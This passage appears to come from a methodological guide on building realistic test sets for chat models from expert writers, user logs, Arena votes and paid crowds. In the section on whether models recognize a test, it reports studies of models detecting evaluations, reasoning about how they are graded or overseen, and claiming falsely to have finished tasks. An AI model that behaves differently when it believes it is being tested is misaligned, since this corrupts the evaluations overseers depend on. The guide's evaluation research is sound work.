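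UbuntuGuard tests whether a model can tell which conversation breaks the rules, as a guard model does when it screens a chat model's conversations. The scores therefore don't measure how a chat model would reply. On a scale where 100 means no missed violations and no false alarms, a large DeepSeek model scored 98 in English and 81 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. A guard model from Nvidia's NeMo line fell from 37 to 1. Some of the drop may come from the translations. Four volunteers each reviewed 20 items in one language before the team chose its cutoff for translation quality, and the team applied the same cutoff to languages that no volunteer had checked.

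The experts supplied situations that an outside team would probably have missed, but language models and a translation program produced the wording of the conversations. A test built this way can include Nigerian health beliefs without reflecting how a young Nigerian would ask about them.

Azime and colleagues had the language model Grok 3 write scenarios for each country, and three people from that country judged whether each one was plausible and culturally authentic. Native speakers also labeled the prompts and reviewed the translations. This process lets reviewers remove false details, but they can't easily add situations that the model didn't generate.

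Their results also show why someone has to read the replies. Models often failed to help with harmful requests because their command of the language was too poor, not because they refused. Gaikwad's copyright requests raised the same problem. An automatic judge may count a garbled reply as safe, but that apparent safety could disappear once the developer improves the model's Hausa.

### Hiring specialist writers

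Specialists can also fill gaps in subject knowledge or writing skill. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example in medicine. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties took part. They listed types of situation, and a language model turned these into most of the conversations. Others came from physicians' own attempts to make models fail and from common health searches. The physicians then wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, puts the total at 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

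Physicians mainly contribute better judgment. A software engineer might approve a polite, accurate reply about indigestion that never asks about chest pain, but a physician would know that this omission is dangerous. Several physicians agreed on criteria for critical behaviors, such as sending someone to emergency care.

Their knowledge of patients is less complete, because they mostly meet people who have already decided to see a doctor. A model also generated the wording of most of the conversations. *ClinConsensus* instead started from anonymized records of clinical practice in China. These records reflect local medicine, but they again cover only people who reached a clinic.

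In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined six public benchmarks for health AI, including HealthBench. They had a language model label 18,707 consumer questions by features such as the patient's age, the purpose of the question and whether it included test results. Two physicians checked some of the labels and found 97 percent of them reasonable. Eleven percent of the questions mentioned children or older adults. The purpose of 5.5 percent was to manage a chronic disease, while chronic conditions account for 39 percent of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Malaria appeared 39 times and tuberculosis 25 times.

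Most of these figures combine all six benchmarks, some of which consist of web searches or forum posts, so physicians are not responsible for every gap. Doctor visits are also a doubtful target for chatbot test questions, since people may turn to a chatbot precisely for questions they wouldn't take to a clinic. The shortage of questions involving suicidal thoughts can be traced more closely to HealthBench. Only nine of the 73 came from the group made up of HealthBench and two sets of fitness-tracker data, so HealthBench had at most nine among its consumer conversations, even though a person in crisis may well talk to a chatbot at length. Rajkomar and colleagues conclude only that these benchmarks give little or no evidence about whether models do worse on the missing questions.

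Evaluators can also hire professional script writers. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a dataset of 800 conversations averaging about 11 turns. The researchers work at Upwork, the freelance marketplace where they hired the writers, so they have a commercial interest in the value of such work. They chose novelists, teachers and copywriters after a paid trial, gave them scenarios such as canceling a subscription or helping a beginner to cook, and let them decide how each conversation unfolded. The conversations are livelier than a list of questions. In one, a user wants to make an Italian pizza that isn't a pizza and then asks for inedible ingredients, provided they are Italian.

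The new limits come partly from quality control. Proofreaders and other professionals checked every conversation for coherence and naturalness, and the team revised or removed inconsistent and repetitive ones. Real users are often inconsistent and repetitive, as *What's Up, Doc?* found in health chats, so the editing may have removed some of the behavior a test should include. All the conversations are in English, and the team avoided coding and difficult mathematics. Writers also wrote both sides of each conversation, so the user reacts to a scripted assistant instead of the model under test.

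UPHELD also shows why Geva and colleagues' advice still matters. Subasic and colleagues trained an open-weight model on part of the dataset and tested it on the rest. Its replies matched the writers' replies in content and style about 40 percent better than those of older models without this training, but ratings of whether a reply was reasonable were similar across models. If some writers contributed to both parts, the model may have learned their style more than how to hold a better conversation.

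### Planning a grid before anyone writes

Writers fall back on familiar cases when they have a free choice. A team can prevent some of this by deciding what to write before it writes anything. The simplest method is a grid that crosses four features of a conversation: who is asking, what they want, which language they use and how they write. For the health insurer, the grid might look like this:

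| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| User | New member; parent of a small child; older member with several prescriptions; person acting for a relative; member with a chronic illness; member whose claim was refused |
| Task | Find a doctor; estimate a cost; understand a bill; appeal a decision; describe a symptom; ask about a medicine; interpret a lab result; change personal details |
| Language | English; Vietnamese; a mixture of the two |
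| Style | Brief and vague; long and disorganized; leading question; pasted document |

The values should come from outside the writing team where possible, for example from call-center records, complaints and the languages that members speak. The 16 features that Rajkomar and colleagues used are a good source for a medical test. They include whether a question needs clarification and how urgent it is, which writers might forget to vary.

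This grid has 6 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 576 combinations. The team first crosses out any that make no sense and marks those where a mistake would be dangerous, such as an older member with several prescriptions asking vaguely about a medicine. It should write several conversations for each dangerous combination. If it can't cover all the rest, it can choose combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. For the full grid, 48 conversations are enough. They would include a Vietnamese speaker with a pasted document and a parent with a lab result, but not necessarily a Vietnamese-speaking parent who pastes in a lab result.

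A coordinator then assigns combinations to writers at random, so that nobody can keep to comfortable ones, and spreads the work evenly. Each writer gets a description of the situation and, if examples are needed, a different random set of them. People who speak Vietnamese at home should write the Vietnamese conversations instead of translating English ones. Proofreaders should correct mistakes about the situation but leave the user's misspellings and confusion in place.

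The grid is also a fixed list, so Gaikwad's objection applies to it. Before writing any conversations, the team should show the grid to people outside the company, such as patient groups or interpreters, and ask which rows are missing. They might point out that teenagers often deal with the insurer for parents who speak little English. The team should also publish the combinations it left empty, as Gaikwad recommends for languages and jurisdictions. The grid gives rare combinations as much space as common ones, so to estimate the overall failure rate, the team still needs to weight the results by how common each combination is.

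### Signs of a narrow set

An evaluator can find some signs of narrowness in the text of the prompts. She can sort them by their first few words to see whether a few openings account for most of them, then compare those openings with the examples in the writers' instructions. She can also remove prompts that differ from another by only a few words and count how many remain, since near-copies add little evidence.

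If two people wrote most of the set, or if a simple classifier can tell who wrote a prompt, the writers' habits have probably shaped the test. The most direct check is to have a few new people, preferably from another place and profession, write a small batch of prompts for the same combinations. If the model's failure rate clearly differs between the old and new prompts, the original score depended on who wrote the prompts. The new batch has to be large enough to rule out chance, and someone should check that it isn't simply harder.

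Omissions can also be signs of a narrow set. Perhaps no user in it misspells a word, gives an age under 18 or over 65, mentions a country, changes the subject or leaves out a fact that the model needs. Every failure may also belong to a category the team listed before it started. This can happen because the list is good, or because the judge had no label for anything else.

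## Sampling conversations from real users

Test writers can only guess how users will phrase a request and which facts they will leave out. A log of real conversations contains the actual wording, as well as requests that no writer would have invented. An evaluator can draw her test from a log, but her choices about what to remove and how to sample the rest change which users the test represents.

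### The main collections

The best-known public log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), dates from ChatGPT's first years and contains a million conversations, with over 2.5 million turns. The records include each user's country, state and a scrambled internet address, so researchers can link conversations that probably came from the same person. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other large early collection, has less of this information. Its users talked to 25 models, either on a demonstration site for the Vicuna model or on Chatbot Arena (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*). LMArena (2025), the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, released a newer public set of 140,000 conversations.

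Companies hold much larger logs but usually publish only percentages. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed conversations with Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's own records in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Williams and colleagues used the most recent large sample for OpenAI's replay method.

| Collection | Period | Conversations | Can outsiders read them? |
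|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2023 | 1 million | Yes |
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 (later version to July 2025) | 1 million (later version over 3 million) | Yes |
| Bing Copilot, daily samples | April to September 2024 | 175,000 | No |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 1.1 million | No |
| LMArena release | April to July 2025 | 140,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI's replay study | August 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 million | No |

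### Why the logs disagree about what people ask

Hicke and Tomlinson used the same language model to label conversations from Copilot and WildChat, so their figures can be compared directly. In this table, occasional users were active on 1 to 10 days and frequent users on 26 or more.

| Subject | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
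| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users resemble Copilot's frequent users more than Copilot's occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is probably because WildChat's makers offered free access to ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI software. Copilot users were already at a search engine, and many only wanted a quick fact. Simple lookups made up 62 percent of Copilot tasks at the start of the six months, compared with 32 percent in the early WildChat data. Chatterji and colleagues put programming at about 4 percent of ChatGPT messages, close to the Copilot figure. Jung and colleagues found that programming and AI account for roughly 30 percent of Chatbot Arena prompts. The researchers defined their categories differently,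 so only large gaps between their figures are meaningful.

The public logs also differ from each other. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a search tool for both logs and reports a cluster of WildChat conversations that produce prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. An evaluator who treats either log as representative of general use may end up testing tasks from a few people's hobbies or jobs.

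Logs also become less representative over time. By the end of the period studied, lookups had fallen to 49 percent of Copilot tasks, and the share that involved writing a text had nearly doubled to 11.6 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 individual users and found that their habits hardly changed. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from the start. A log from last year therefore mostly describes last year's users, and adding newer conversations from the same people would not make it representative of next year's users.

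Frequent Copilot users hold more conversations per day and send more messages in each one, so a random sample of conversations reflects their habits more than a random sample of users would. To estimate how many users encounter a failure, an evaluator should first pick users at random and then sample conversations from each.

### Consent and personal data

Evaluators need the right to use conversations before they sample them. WildChat's users opted in explicitly. OpenAI's replay study used chats from people who allow the company to improve its models with their data. It left out Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want to keep, along with business accounts, requests from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say their failure rates best represent the conversations that remain after these exclusions. The study therefore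 misses conversations in which a user attaches a blood test or a lease, where a wrong reply could do serious harm.

People who consent to share their conversations may ask about different things than people who don't. Someone who wants to discuss a miscarriage or a debt has more reason to choose a private mode than someone who wants a poem. Nobody outside the company can measure this difference, because that would require the conversations that users withheld.

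Software then deletes names, email addresses, financial details and similar information. This protects users but leaves gaps in the text, so the evaluator can't test whether a model would misuse an account number, for example. Filling the gaps with invented details of the same kind can restore some realism. Someone should also read a sample afterwards, because a person's job, town and illness together may identify them even without a name.

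### Duplicates and automated traffic

Logs contain many repeated messages. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to models made by their company, Cohere. Removing exact and near copies cut the monthly sets by 20 percent on average, and by 26.5 percent in the worst month. They found near copies using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two prompts counted as near copies if their similarity was above 0.95, where 1 means identical.

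Some copies are worth removing because no person typed them one by one. In the later version of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found many messages with identical templates for jobs such as translation, apparently sent by programs using the free access. This traffic caused such large spikes that they discarded everything from September 2024 onward. Other copies come from many people asking the same question. If 3,000 members of a health plan ask how to replace a lost card, deleting 2,999 of those messages makes a common need look rare. The evaluator can instead keep one message and weight it by the number of copies. She also has to decide whether automated requests belong in her target distribution.

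### Topics and samples within them

Evaluators first group the conversations in the cleaned log so that subjects with few conversations still appear in the sample. One method is clustering, in which a program computes an embedding for each conversation and groups those with similar embeddings, and a person or a model then names each group. Another is to have a model label each conversation from a fixed list. Hicke and Tomlinson used labels for nine purposes and thirty subjects. In earlier work with similar instructions, a model's labels agreed with people's at 0.57 for purpose and 0.70 for subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some conversations will be put in the wrong group.

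Suppose an insurer has 100,000 conversations in 200 clusters and draws five from each. A cluster of 8,000 questions about lost cards then contributes as many test conversations as a cluster of 50 appeals over fertility treatment. The test covers both topics, but each lost-card conversation represents 1,600 real ones and each appeal represents only 10. The evaluator can estimate the overall failure rate in real use only if she keeps these numbers and weights the results by them.

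Simpler exclusions can remove more than half of a log. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) keeps only the 478,498 English transcripts of WildChat's 1,039,785. It then drops conversations in which the model refused at once, and those that WildChat's labels mark as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. From the rest, it draws 100,000 at random. These cuts suit a study of ordinary conversations in English. A safety test built the same way couldn't detect a model that refuses harmless requests, and would leave out many of the vague messages that real users send.

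### Selecting hard cases: WildBench and Arena-Hard

Current models answer most everyday requests well, so benchmark makers often keep only difficult ones. WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) selects 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations. It uses language models to rate each task's difficulty, drops the easy ones, and has people review the rest. Arena-Hard sorts Chatbot Arena prompts by topic, uses a model to score them for qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and draws 500 English prompts from high-scoring topics. It also uses a language model to judge the replies.

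Singh and colleagues report a 98.6 percent correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. A small set of hard prompts can therefore rank models in nearly the same order as a much larger test. But like OpenAI's sets of hard cases, it can't measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

Difficulty ratings also favor messages that look demanding, such as long programming problems. Someone who writes "bad indigestion since lunch, what can i take" may be having a heart attack, but a rater that looks for complexity would probably discard the message. OpenAI's LASER method instead combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most useful for a safety evaluation, according to OpenAI's alignment blog. A sample chosen this way overstates how common safety problems are unless the evaluator corrects for the selection.

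### Arena and its volunteers

Chatbot Arena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, collects new prompts all the time. For each request, the visitor sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chat model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

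P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with three times its opponent's strength should win 75 percent of their contests. Two models that never competed directly can still be scored relative to each other if they faced the same opponents.

In January 2026, the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* reported 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By June, Arena was reporting more than 10 million, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so people who vote have far more influence than those who don't.

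LMArena described its participants as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving proportions. Singh and colleagues think the site leans toward developers. They mention a released set of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A limit of 12,000 characters per prompt also excluded long documents. The site may encourage some requests. In November 2026, all six starter tasks on Arena's home page involved building something, such as a website, an app or a browser game.

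Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of the site's prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 percent. The share in Chinese more than doubled, to 16.4 percent, in the month the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2 percent by January 2025. Because the mix of languages changes, a model's score can depend on when people voted on it.

### The dispute over Arena's rankings

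*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which draws on two million votes involving 243 models, accuses Arena of favoring a few large companies. Most of its authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

One complaint is that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

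Arena's *Our response* points out that the margins of error for the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this noise. Arena argues more convincingly that the benefit is small and temporary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. Arena also promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The software developer Simon Willison objected to Arena's first public reply, arguing that companies still had an incentive to submit dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the weaker ones.

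Collecting new votes corrects for a version's lucky results but not for its being chosen because it suits Arena's visitors, since the new votes come from the same population. Arena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit, which is reasonable if Arena's visitors resemble those companies' customers.

The other complaint is about unequal access to prompts. A company that runs its own model sees every message Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 percent and that an earlier figure of 8.8 percent had left out models such as Llama. The paper's shares for its two classes of open model add up to 38.6 percent, so the two sides mostly disagree here about which models to call open.

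Prompts from one month help predict the next month's. Of the December 2024 prompts in Cohere's data, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it and compared them with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of its training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly.

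Arena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with a machine judge, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on Arena itself. The objection is fair, even though the two rankings usually agree, because training can improve a model's ratings from the machine judge more than its ratings from voters. The MMLU comparison is also weak evidence that the training was useful only for Arena, because better conversation wouldn't raise a model's MMLU score.

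Votes can also be careless or dishonest, because some visitors have no reason to vote carefully and others want to promote a particular model. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) shows that if 10 percent of votes are poor, models can move by up to five places in the ranking. Collecting more votes reduces random noise but doesn't correct for a campaign that consistently favors one model.

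Arena now also sells services to companies whose models it ranks. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), its revenue comes from selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. In October Arena added an alignment ranking, which covers actions the user didn't ask for, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can detect that they are being tested, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

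### The replay problem

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real programming sessions, warns against comparing models by their logs because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Users may give their hardest work to the model they trust most, which would make that model look worse. Replaying the same conversations with every model removes this difference, but after the first reply, the user's recorded messages may no longer fit what the model said.

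Suppose a user asked for a birthday cake recipe, the old model suggested one with eggs, and the user answered, "I told you, she's allergic to eggs." If the new model suggests an egg-free cake, the recorded complaint no longer fits the conversation. The new model may apologize for a mistake it didn't make, and a judge may mark it down for that. If it instead points out that its recipe has no eggs, a judge who compares the reply with the original transcript may be confused.

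The simplest way to test a new model on recorded conversations is to use only the opening messages, which don't depend on any reply, but this misses everything that goes wrong later. OpenAI's method keeps the old model's earlier replies and replaces only the last one, so the user's last message fits what came before it. But the new model has to continue from answers it might never have given, so the test can't show whether it would have avoided an earlier quarrel with the user. A live or simulated user could respond to what the new model actually says.

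Long recorded conversations are also a biased sample. Some users kept writing because the old model hadn't solved their problem, while those who got a good answer left after one reply. A sample of tenth messages may therefore contain many situations where the old model had failed, and there would be fewer of them in real use with a better model.

Williams and colleagues measured how much the old replies distort their forecasts. They used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4, and the failure rates usually differed only modestly. Their largest forecasting error was a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the real operating conditions, their largest error would have been about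 a factor of 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement. All of these models belong to one series, so a new model with a very different style might fit the old conversations less well.

Tools make replay harder because a search result or a file may have changed since the original conversation. For about 120,000 programming sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI then used a third model to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. This model mistook the simulation for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these aids, the rate was 11.6 percent.

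### Do models recognize a test?

Williams and colleagues also used production conversations to find out how artificial traditional tests look. They gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent across six groups of traditional tests.

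This gap partly reflects the choice of tests, which included mathematics competition problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to provoke scheming. The model often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. A well-written message from an imaginary patient might be much harder to identify as a test. When the model mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often testing it informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

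A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily think about it while answering. Another measure is how often a model reasons about how someone would oversee or grade its work. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.84 percent of answers to one set of technical questions and 76 percent of tests for cheating on tasks. The risk is therefore greatest in tests of a model's honesty, where a change in behavior would also distort the result most.

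Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, tested whether writing style alone can make a model suspect a test. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, with one paragraph in each pair in the style of an AI researcher and the other in the style of an ordinary user, and attached programming questions. The researcher style raised the models' estimated probability of a test by 13 to 27 percentage points. Even when the system prompt described the model as serving real users, the estimate remained between 15 and 55 percent. The researcher paragraphs were exaggerated, with technical terms and citations throughout, so a typical in-house prompt probably has a smaller effect. Still, staff who write test messages should write them in the style of ordinary users.

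Outsiders can get some of the benefit of production data from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three newer models. The estimated failure rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outside auditor can use WildChat to help find the larger problems, but not to reliably tell which of two similar models is better. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because its users were talking to OpenAI's.

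### Who is missing from the logs

A log contains nothing from people who never used the product. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* cites OpenAI's finding that 30 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. The other 70 percent, and everyone without internet access, left no record in a typical week. Consumer growth is increasingly coming from outside the United States, so future users may speak different languages and have different needs from those in the log.

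People who try a chatbot and give up leave only a few messages. Their conversations are especially useful because a bad reply may have driven them away, but the log rarely contains the reason. On Copilot, occasional users finished fewer of their tasks than frequent users did, although the labels were unreliable because conversations in which someone only said hello often counted as unfinished. An evaluator can reserve part of the sample for people who came once and never returned, and can ask some of them why they left.

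Users who opted out are harder to reach, because studying their conversations without permission would defeat the purpose of opting out. The evaluator can at least publish the share of users or messages her sample excludes. If 20 percent of an insurer's members keep their chats private, the test result describes only the other 80 percent, and the failure rate for the private chats is unknown.

An insurer that hasn't launched its assistant has no user conversations of its own to sample. It could take realistic phrasing from WildChat and the subjects that members raise from call-center records. Neither source would show how a 70-year-old member who has always phoned would write to a chatbot for the first time. To find out, the insurer would have to invite some of these members to try the assistant.

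## Paying a crowd to hold ordinary conversations

An evaluator who can't find certain kinds of users in a log can pay similar people to talk to the model. The insurer could recruit Vietnamese speakers or people over 70 and ask each of them for a few conversations with its assistant before launch. The evaluator can also ask participants about their age, education and experience with chatbots, which logs rarely record. But participants are there because they are paid, and what they write depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the task.

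### Setting up the work

The evaluator first needs somewhere to recruit participants. Prolific, an online platform popular with academic researchers, finds and pays them but doesn't host the task. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the evaluator builds her own page, and Prolific can pass along each participant's identifier so she can see which conversations came from the same person. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, now looks like a poor choice. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people in the United States on each platform in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8 percent of the Prolific participants of using a chatbot to write answers, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval rates above 98 percent from earlier tasks, so this common entry requirement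 didn't keep the suspected chatbot users out.

Without quotas, the sample consists of whoever responds first. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) opened a survey to Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. About 71 percent of the 2,500 participants lived in the United Kingdom, which had only 32 percent of the active workers in the three countries. The time of day the survey opened may have contributed. Quotas for country, age or language prevent such imbalances if the platform has enough people in each group.

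A fixed sum per conversation gives participants a reason to finish quickly, while hourly pay gives them a reason to work slowly. A common compromise is to pay a fixed sum for the whole task, based on an hourly rate and the expected time. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for their five-minute survey and $2.50 for a ten-minute version. To collect the conversations in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

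Participants can choose their own topics or follow a scenario, such as planning a meal around an allergy. Free choice can bring up subjects the evaluator hasn't thought of. Scenarios make conversations easier to compare but limit them to situations on the evaluator's list. The evaluator also has to decide how long conversations should be. PRISM required at least two turns and asked people to vary their conversations up to ten. The average was 3.4 turns, and many people stopped at the minimum. A higher minimum produces longer conversations, but some of the extra turns may be padding.

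A few enthusiasts can end up writing most of a test, as happened in Anthropic's 2022 collection of attacks. A cap on conversations per person prevents this, and PRISM asked each participant for six.

Quality checks come last. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), which surveyed 200 people on Prolific, asked participants to use their own words, used Prolific's detector for machine-written text and included three attention checks. The researchers also read every free-text answer, and kept two people who had each failed one attention check because their other answers were coherent. For test conversations, the checks should remove people who paste in a chatbot's text or ignore the model's replies, but keep people who just spell badly.

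### Meena: fixed contexts and free conversation

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) tested their chatbot Meena and several others in both fixed and free conversations. For the fixed test, they wrote or collected 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and each chatbot supplied the next reply. For the free test, the chatbot opened with "Hi!" and a crowdworker talked to it about anything for 14 to 28 turns, counting both sides. They aimed for at least 100 free conversations per chatbot. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. A chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

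Meena scored about the same on both tests, but DialoGPT and Cleverbot swapped ranks. DialoGPT scored 51 percent on the fixed contexts and 48 percent in free conversation, while Cleverbot scored 44 and 56 percent. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that Cleverbot could steer free conversations toward familiar subjects. It also handled greetings and goodbyes well, which made up a good part of each conversation.

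They acknowledged that both tests were biased. Some openings in the fixed set came from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, and the longer contexts extended the shorter ones. The set therefore consisted mostly of small talk, with no arithmetic and no questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. Free conversation removed some of this bias, but it may have given too much weight to the beginnings and endings of conversations, and 28 turns may be too few to test deep topics or long-term memory. Evaluators also couldn't use free conversation to directly compare two chatbots' replies to the same message.

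The free conversations revealed a fault that would have been hard to see in three-turn contexts. An early version of Meena repeated itself toward the end of about a third of the free conversations. In one, it answered question after question by saying it would love to go to Japan. The team added a rule that blocked such repetition, and its score in free conversation rose from 74 to 79 percent.

### PRISM: a crowd from 75 countries

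Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 to study how people's preferences about chatbots differ, but its opening messages can also serve as test prompts. Through Prolific, they recruited 1,500 English speakers who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They aimed for at least 300 people in each of the United Kingdom and United States samples, which roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's workers elsewhere live mostly in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people.

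Participants filled out a survey about themselves. The researchers then asked them to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. In all, 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, the participant rated the answers on a sliding scale, and the favorite continued the conversation. The researchers told the models to reply in 50 words or fewer. This limit makes users' later messages less useful for testing, because someone who received a full answer might have asked something else.

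To find out whether different people start different conversations, Kirk and colleagues used software that grouped 70 percent of the opening messages into 22 topics. The instructions strongly affected which topics people raised. Free conversations were more often about recipes, travel or popular culture, and controversial ones were more often about abortion, gender or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Only climate change came up about equally often under all three instructions.

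Participants' backgrounds had some effect too. After accounting for the instructions, 11 percent of the tested links between a personal trait and a topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. But people with different backgrounds also asked the same things. Seven religious and seven nonreligious participants wrote the messages in one cluster asking whether God exists. In 84 percent of such small clusters, the participants were at least as diverse as a random draw would have been.

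An evaluator who wants more topics may therefore gain more by changing the instructions than by adding another nationality. The topic analysis didn't measure wording, so this conclusion doesn't extend to it. The analysis may also understate the differences between countries, because everyone wrote in English.

The choice of participants changed the ranking of the models. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the results varied so much that they barely separated the top ten models. Cohere's Command came first in the full sample and under all three instructions, but fell to fifth in one region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. The regional samples outside the United States and the United Kingdom probably averaged fewer than 200 people, so some of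 these differences may be noise, as in the random draws. Rankings also depended on the topic, with Zephyr-7B doing well in controversial conversations and poorly in free ones, and Claude 2 doing the opposite.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups, of 10 or 20, more often chose a model that the wider population rated lower. In the American data, models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the whole population slightly better than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but suited nonwhite participants less well. An average over all users can hide such a loss, which is another reason to report results for each stratum separately.

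PRISM still under-represents nonwhite people, people outside Western countries and people with less education. All its conversations are in English, and it includes only a few countries from most regions. Its participants were all Prolific workers, and only 10 percent said they weren't familiar with language models at all.

### NIST's pilot with ordinary users

In a pilot in the fall of 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the same applications with scripted prompts, ordinary users and attackers. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. Five organizations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. In its *ARIA Field Tester Orientation*, NIST asked the ordinary users, called field testers, to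 behave as they normally would. They first talked to an application about any topic they liked, then worked on the assigned task for as many messages as they wanted and filled in a questionnaire.

Annotators rated the resulting conversations for faults such as irrelevant answers and broken rules. For three example applications, NIST (2025) published scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The averages below include only the five questions that annotators answered for both scripted prompts and field testers.

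| Application | Scripted prompts | Field testers |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 2.1 |
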